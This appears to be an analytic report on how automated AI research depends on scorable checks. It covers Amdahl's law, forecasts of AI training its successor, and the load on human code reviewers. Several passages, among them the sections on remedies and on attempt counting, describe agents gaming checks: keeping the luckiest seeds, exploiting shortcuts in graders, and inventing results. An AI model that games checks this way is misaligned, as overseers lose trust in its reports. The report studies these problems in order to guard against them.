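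These tasks all come from one organisation, Epoch, whose staff set the standard. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. Before the October round, it dropped a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch already automates part of its charting. The claim that models fail every task therefore applies only to the tasks that remain.

### What explains the difference?

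Claude Opus 4.8 did well on the ten alignment failures and badly in the shadow evaluations, so a difference in models can't explain the contrast between those two studies. But almost everything else differed as well:

| | Ten alignment failures | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Five in parallel on each failure | One main agent with helpers |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Agent software | Built for this kind of research | General-purpose |
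| Feedback during the work | A score for each method | Written reviews by AI systems |
| Goal | Better benchmark scores | An original, publishable paper |

The different goals alone could explain much of the contrast. An agent could correct an alignment failure with a known method, and most did. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. A paper that reused a known method would probably not have satisfied the reviewers in the shadow evaluations, who wanted an original contribution.

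The software may have helped too. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from their system, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results are only suggestive. In the shadow evaluations, most of the failures remained after Kirgis and colleagues changed both the model and the software, but they spent less time refining the second set-up. More reasoning did improve the papers, as earlier trials with less of it had produced worse writing and shallower reading.

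The scores probably mattered because they let the agents compare one attempt with the next. An agent working on deception learned after each training run whether its latest method was better than the last, and a poor guess did little harm because it had many more tries. In the shadow evaluations, the model's own reviews rejected every draft, so the agent could not easily tell which changes were helping. GRPO has the same difficulty when every attempt in a group fails.

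Giving agents a score doesn't remove all their weaknesses. In the weak-to-strong study, agents without assigned directions also settled on a few ideas too early, even though they could test as many as they liked. Some work remains difficult even when a program can check much of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. Tests can catch many faults in such code, so a missing check probably doesn't explain the low rate.

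Results also depend on the length of the task and the quality of the model. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The shadow evaluations used questions that researchers had worked on for months, and models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

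To isolate the effect of the check, someone could run two versions of the tables task with the same model, software and budget. One agent would get only written reviews, while the other could also submit each detector to a server that measured how well the detector recognised changes in data the agent had never seen. If the agent with the server kept looking for a better detector while the other stopped after 14 hours, that would be good evidence that the lack of a score had held the second agent back. The experiment would need many repetitions, and experts would still have to judge whether the paper was original, because the score would cover only the detector.

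## Does the shortage of strong checks limit automated research?

Agents improve fastest on work that a program can score. But research also requires choosing which questions to pursue and interpreting surprising results, which no program can score. If people and agents stay slow at these tasks, research as a whole can't speed up much, however fast the scorable work becomes.

### Amdahl's law

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, support this argument with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design for the overall gain when only part of a process becomes faster:

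overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them on scorable work. If agents do that work 100 times faster, it takes 0.6 days, but the other 40 days remain. The project now takes 40.6 days, which is about 2.5 times faster.

Finishing the scorable work instantly would save only another 0.6 days. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that leading AI companies will have hundreds of thousands of automated workers within a year or two. If those workers could do only scorable work, most of them would add almost nothing to this project. Doing the other work twice as fast would cut the project to 20.6 days.

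The overall speed-up depends heavily on p. With the same hundredfold gain, it is ninefold if 90% of the work is scorable and fiftyfold if 99% is.

Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. Suppose 10 days of careful thought produces an idea that works half the time, while an idea picked at random works one time in 20. If each test takes 30 days, a success takes 80 days on average with careful thought and 600 with random picks. If tests become 100 times faster, those averages fall to 20.6 days and 6 days. A lab that switches from careful thought to random picks therefore gets successes about 13 times faster than before, whereas Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 3.9.

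Wen and colleagues suggest something similar when they ask whether agents need research taste or just enough variety in what they try. But the careless lab, which tries everything, runs ten times as many tests per success. Because most of its ideas are bad, it also needs a test that very rarely passes a bad one.

### What share of research is scorable?

The 60% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the share. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This division may reflect what people want to control as much as what agents do badly.

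Scientists seem to want help with more than the parts of research that can be scored. In ScienceNews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University describes asking lecture audiences whether AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, would help their research. Few people raise their hands, but 80% to 90% do when Xu offers them a junior PhD student instead. A laboratory can check a predicted structure by measuring the protein, but most of a PhD student's work has no comparable check.

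The most detailed estimate for AI research comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It counts three kinds of work as scorable: writing fast code from a precise specification, building internal tools and running cheap experiments with prompts. Most other experiments at AI companies either cost a lot to evaluate or take judgement to design and interpret. The essay concludes that little of today's AI research is straightforwardly easy to verify.

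### Is scorable work enough for rapid progress?

AI companies hope for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to make AI systems cheaper and faster to run, since a program can measure both, but doubt that these gains will lead to improvement in all areas. They also expect other limits, such as computing power, the need for real-world data, and obstacles that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet limiting progress.

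Redwood Research is more optimistic about speed, although it agrees that most AI research is hard to score. In its essay, it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. A main reason is AI's performance on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The task length at which AI succeeds half the time, measured in human working time, seems to be about 20 times as long for these tasks as for METR's standard set.

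According to the essay, a check that is easy to run helps in two ways. Developers can train on it, and an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes as it works. Agents seem to do much worse on tasks that developers can score but the agents can't check themselves. If so, a check the agent can use while working matters more than a check during training.

The case for rapid progress is that much AI research is fairly unimaginative. Agents with mediocre research taste could still speed it up a great deal if they worked like very fast engineers and people supplied the ideas. But they would need to use expensive experiments well, and according to the essay, AI will likely take at least several years to match the best human experts at that.

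The obstacle here is more a shortage of cheap checks than of strong ones. Training a large model with a new method and measuring the result is a good executable check, but a company can afford to do this for only a few ideas. Gains in efficiency therefore matter more than Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction suggests. A company that cuts the cost of training to a tenth can test ten times as many ideas on the same chips, including ideas unrelated to efficiency. It still has to recognise which results will hold for larger models.

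An agent can also improve the software around a model without changing the model. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that worked on this for 17 hours at a cost of about $50. The model Kimi K3 then solved 79 of 89 benchmark tasks, up from 69. The agent added better retries and better detection of repeated actions, which should help on other tasks too. But it was optimising that benchmark score, so the gain elsewhere may be smaller.

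Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI system will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to bayesiansapien's summary of *Import AI 455* (2026). He bases this forecast on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where the best score rose from 2% in 2023 to 93.9%. These benchmarks consist of tasks that can be scored, so they are good evidence of progress on such tasks, but they can't show that this progress is enough for an AI system to train its successor.

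Lee raises a different doubt in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*. Scientists' brains keep learning as they run experiments, but a model's parameters stay fixed after training, so an agent can only leave itself notes. A better check wouldn't solve this unless developers also trained the model on the results. Schmid's example shows that an agent with fixed parameters can improve its tools, though better retries are far from a scientific insight.

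### Will the unscored part stay slow?

Pass-or-fail judgements can hide progress. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), 12 models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 tried to reproduce an experiment in which two AI debaters argue over what digit an image shows. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. One later attempt was nearly right, but a missing minus sign made the two debaters cooperate.

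The earliest attempts were so poor that a check would have had almost nothing to grade, so the task might have seemed impossible to verify. Some research tasks today may seem unverifiable for the same reason. However, the 14 requirements could be written only because this experiment had a known correct form. The result doesn't show that models are getting better at choosing experiments. Redwood Research judges that agents' research taste is improving, but substantially more slowly than their general abilities.

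Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing good metrics. No program can score metric design either, but a lab can reuse a good metric for thousands of experiments, so each result needs less human judgement.

They also argue that a general solution to the problem they study, training a strong model on a weaker one's supervision, would make it possible to automate research that has no score. Suppose experts can pick the better of two research plans only 60% of the time. A developer with such a solution could train a strong model on the experts' flawed judgments and get a judge nearly as good as one trained on correct ones. That judge could then score agents' plans.

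It would be hard to know whether the method had worked. Wen and colleagues could measure success because they had the correct labels, which nobody has for most research plans. A developer would have to trust that a method proven on other tasks also works on this one, but one of the best methods from Wen and colleagues' agents brought no clear gain when the researchers applied it to a larger model.

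### Drift towards scorable problems

The shortage of checks may also change what people work on. If agents can solve one kind of problem in days while another takes people years, researchers and funders have a reason to choose the first kind, even if the second matters more. Wen and colleagues hope instead that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. The outcome probably depends on whether employers and funders reward riskier work that produces fewer results.

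So far there is more evidence of fields advancing at different speeds than of people moving between them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first because validation takes the fewest resources there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science, so checks aren't the only thing that matters.

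Mathematics has the best checks, but many mathematicians object to measuring it by solved problems alone. Those quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* argue that only some of the field's many goals and values concern solving open problems. Collas (2026) quotes an older statement of another goal: "What we are producing is human understanding."

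In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis writes that the hard part of one of his theorems was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts to express it. Once he had the right definitions, the rest was fairly straightforward, and a proof assistant would have checked only that part.

Before AI, a solved problem was a good sign of understanding, because a person could hardly solve a famous problem without understanding it. If AI solves one with a million-line proof that nobody has absorbed, the solution no longer shows that anyone understands the problem. People can still study the proof afterwards, so AI may add to understanding in the end.

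In applied science, a strong check can partly replace understanding. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that discoveries people can't interpret may go unused, but notes that doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works.

### Credit for unchecked claims

A well-checked claim can make the unchecked claims beside it seem more credible. The telescope agent, for example, picked a good target, but its interpretation of the spectrum was not checked. Beneventano and colleagues call it "closure failure" when a paper presents a question as settled before the evidence settles it. Reviews by another model may make this worse if they improve the writing but leave the errors.

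In the Kosmos audit, 85.5% of data analysis statements were accurate, compared with 82.1% of literature statements and 57.9% of synthesis statements. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each type and the errors are independent, all three statements are right 41% of the time. A perfect check on the data analysis would raise this only to 48%. As with Amdahl's law, the parts left unimproved limit the gain, and here synthesis limits it most.

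### The burden on people

When no program can check an agent's work, people usually have to check it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

Experiments remain slow and expensive, as Stanford HAI notes, so untested hypotheses may pile up. A longer list is not harmful in itself, and may help if scientists can tell which hypotheses are worth testing.

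In software, one company's records show how the load can grow. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company that had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached its goal in ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

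| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The company's target, the number of merged pull requests, reflected the extra output but not the smaller share of changes that people reviewed.

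The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and the long-term difficulty of maintaining the code.

Human review is also limited in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers projects from 224 organisations, reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI. The rate was below 30% for people who run fleets of agents, but it was only about 50% for the same group before such agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from who they are and how they work.

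AI reviewers don't remove the burden, partly because people have to check them too. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Developers who used AI for review still struggled with the volume of AI-written code, though the interviews suggest that this volume was why they adopted AI review.

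### Remedies and their costs

Beneventano and colleagues recommend wording each claim no more strongly than its own check allows, so that unchecked claims don't gain credibility from checked ones. The telescope agent would report its choice of target as a finding and its reading of the spectrum as a suggestion. One system in their survey, Data-to-Paper, links every number in a paper to the line of code that produced it. This approach takes extra work and makes papers less impressive. Narrowing a claim also adds no evidence for it. The agents in the shadow evaluations kept narrowing their claims, and the reviewers still rejected both papers.

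Releasing random seeds and execution traces helps others find invented experiments and results that nobody can reproduce. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed come with neither. Storing the files costs little, but Kapoor and Narayanan's team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs of the shadow evaluations. Companies may also have to reveal valuable methods, and published solutions can end up in training data. But traces also preserve failed attempts, which researchers rarely publish, and Wen and colleagues think this could save others from repeating them.

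Reporting the number of attempts guards against lucky results. A reader who knows that an agent tried 20 methods can divide the usual 5% threshold by 20 and demand a result that chance would produce only 0.25% of the time. This stricter threshold requires nearly twice as much data to detect a real effect with the same reliability.

Software can easily count attempts, but someone has to decide what counts as an attempt. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next ones, and repeated the process. Counting only distinct methods would have missed most of those attempts.

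Developers can test a check by giving it work they know to be wrong. If the check rejects all 300 randomly chosen wrong answers, they can be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 1% of such answers. This catches false accepts before an agent learns to exploit them, but experts have to prepare the examples, and the result covers only the kinds of error they included. Developers also have to repeat the test as agents improve and find new shortcuts, as agents did in the weak-to-strong study.

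Letting agents abstain addresses claims that an agent makes only because it has to submit something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. An agent with a probability q of being right gains on average by answering only if:

q > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, an agent scores best by always guessing. With a penalty of 4, it scores best by answering only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, but people then lose the correct answers it was unsure about. The agent also has to judge its own chances well, and training it to do so requires a check that can recognise wrong answers.

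None of these measures gives reviewers more time. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer. At the company they studied, 1.5 times as many reviewers would have to write about 3.1 times as many commented reviews as before to restore written comments to 39% of changes. The company would have to hire more reviewers, give the existing ones more time or merge fewer changes.
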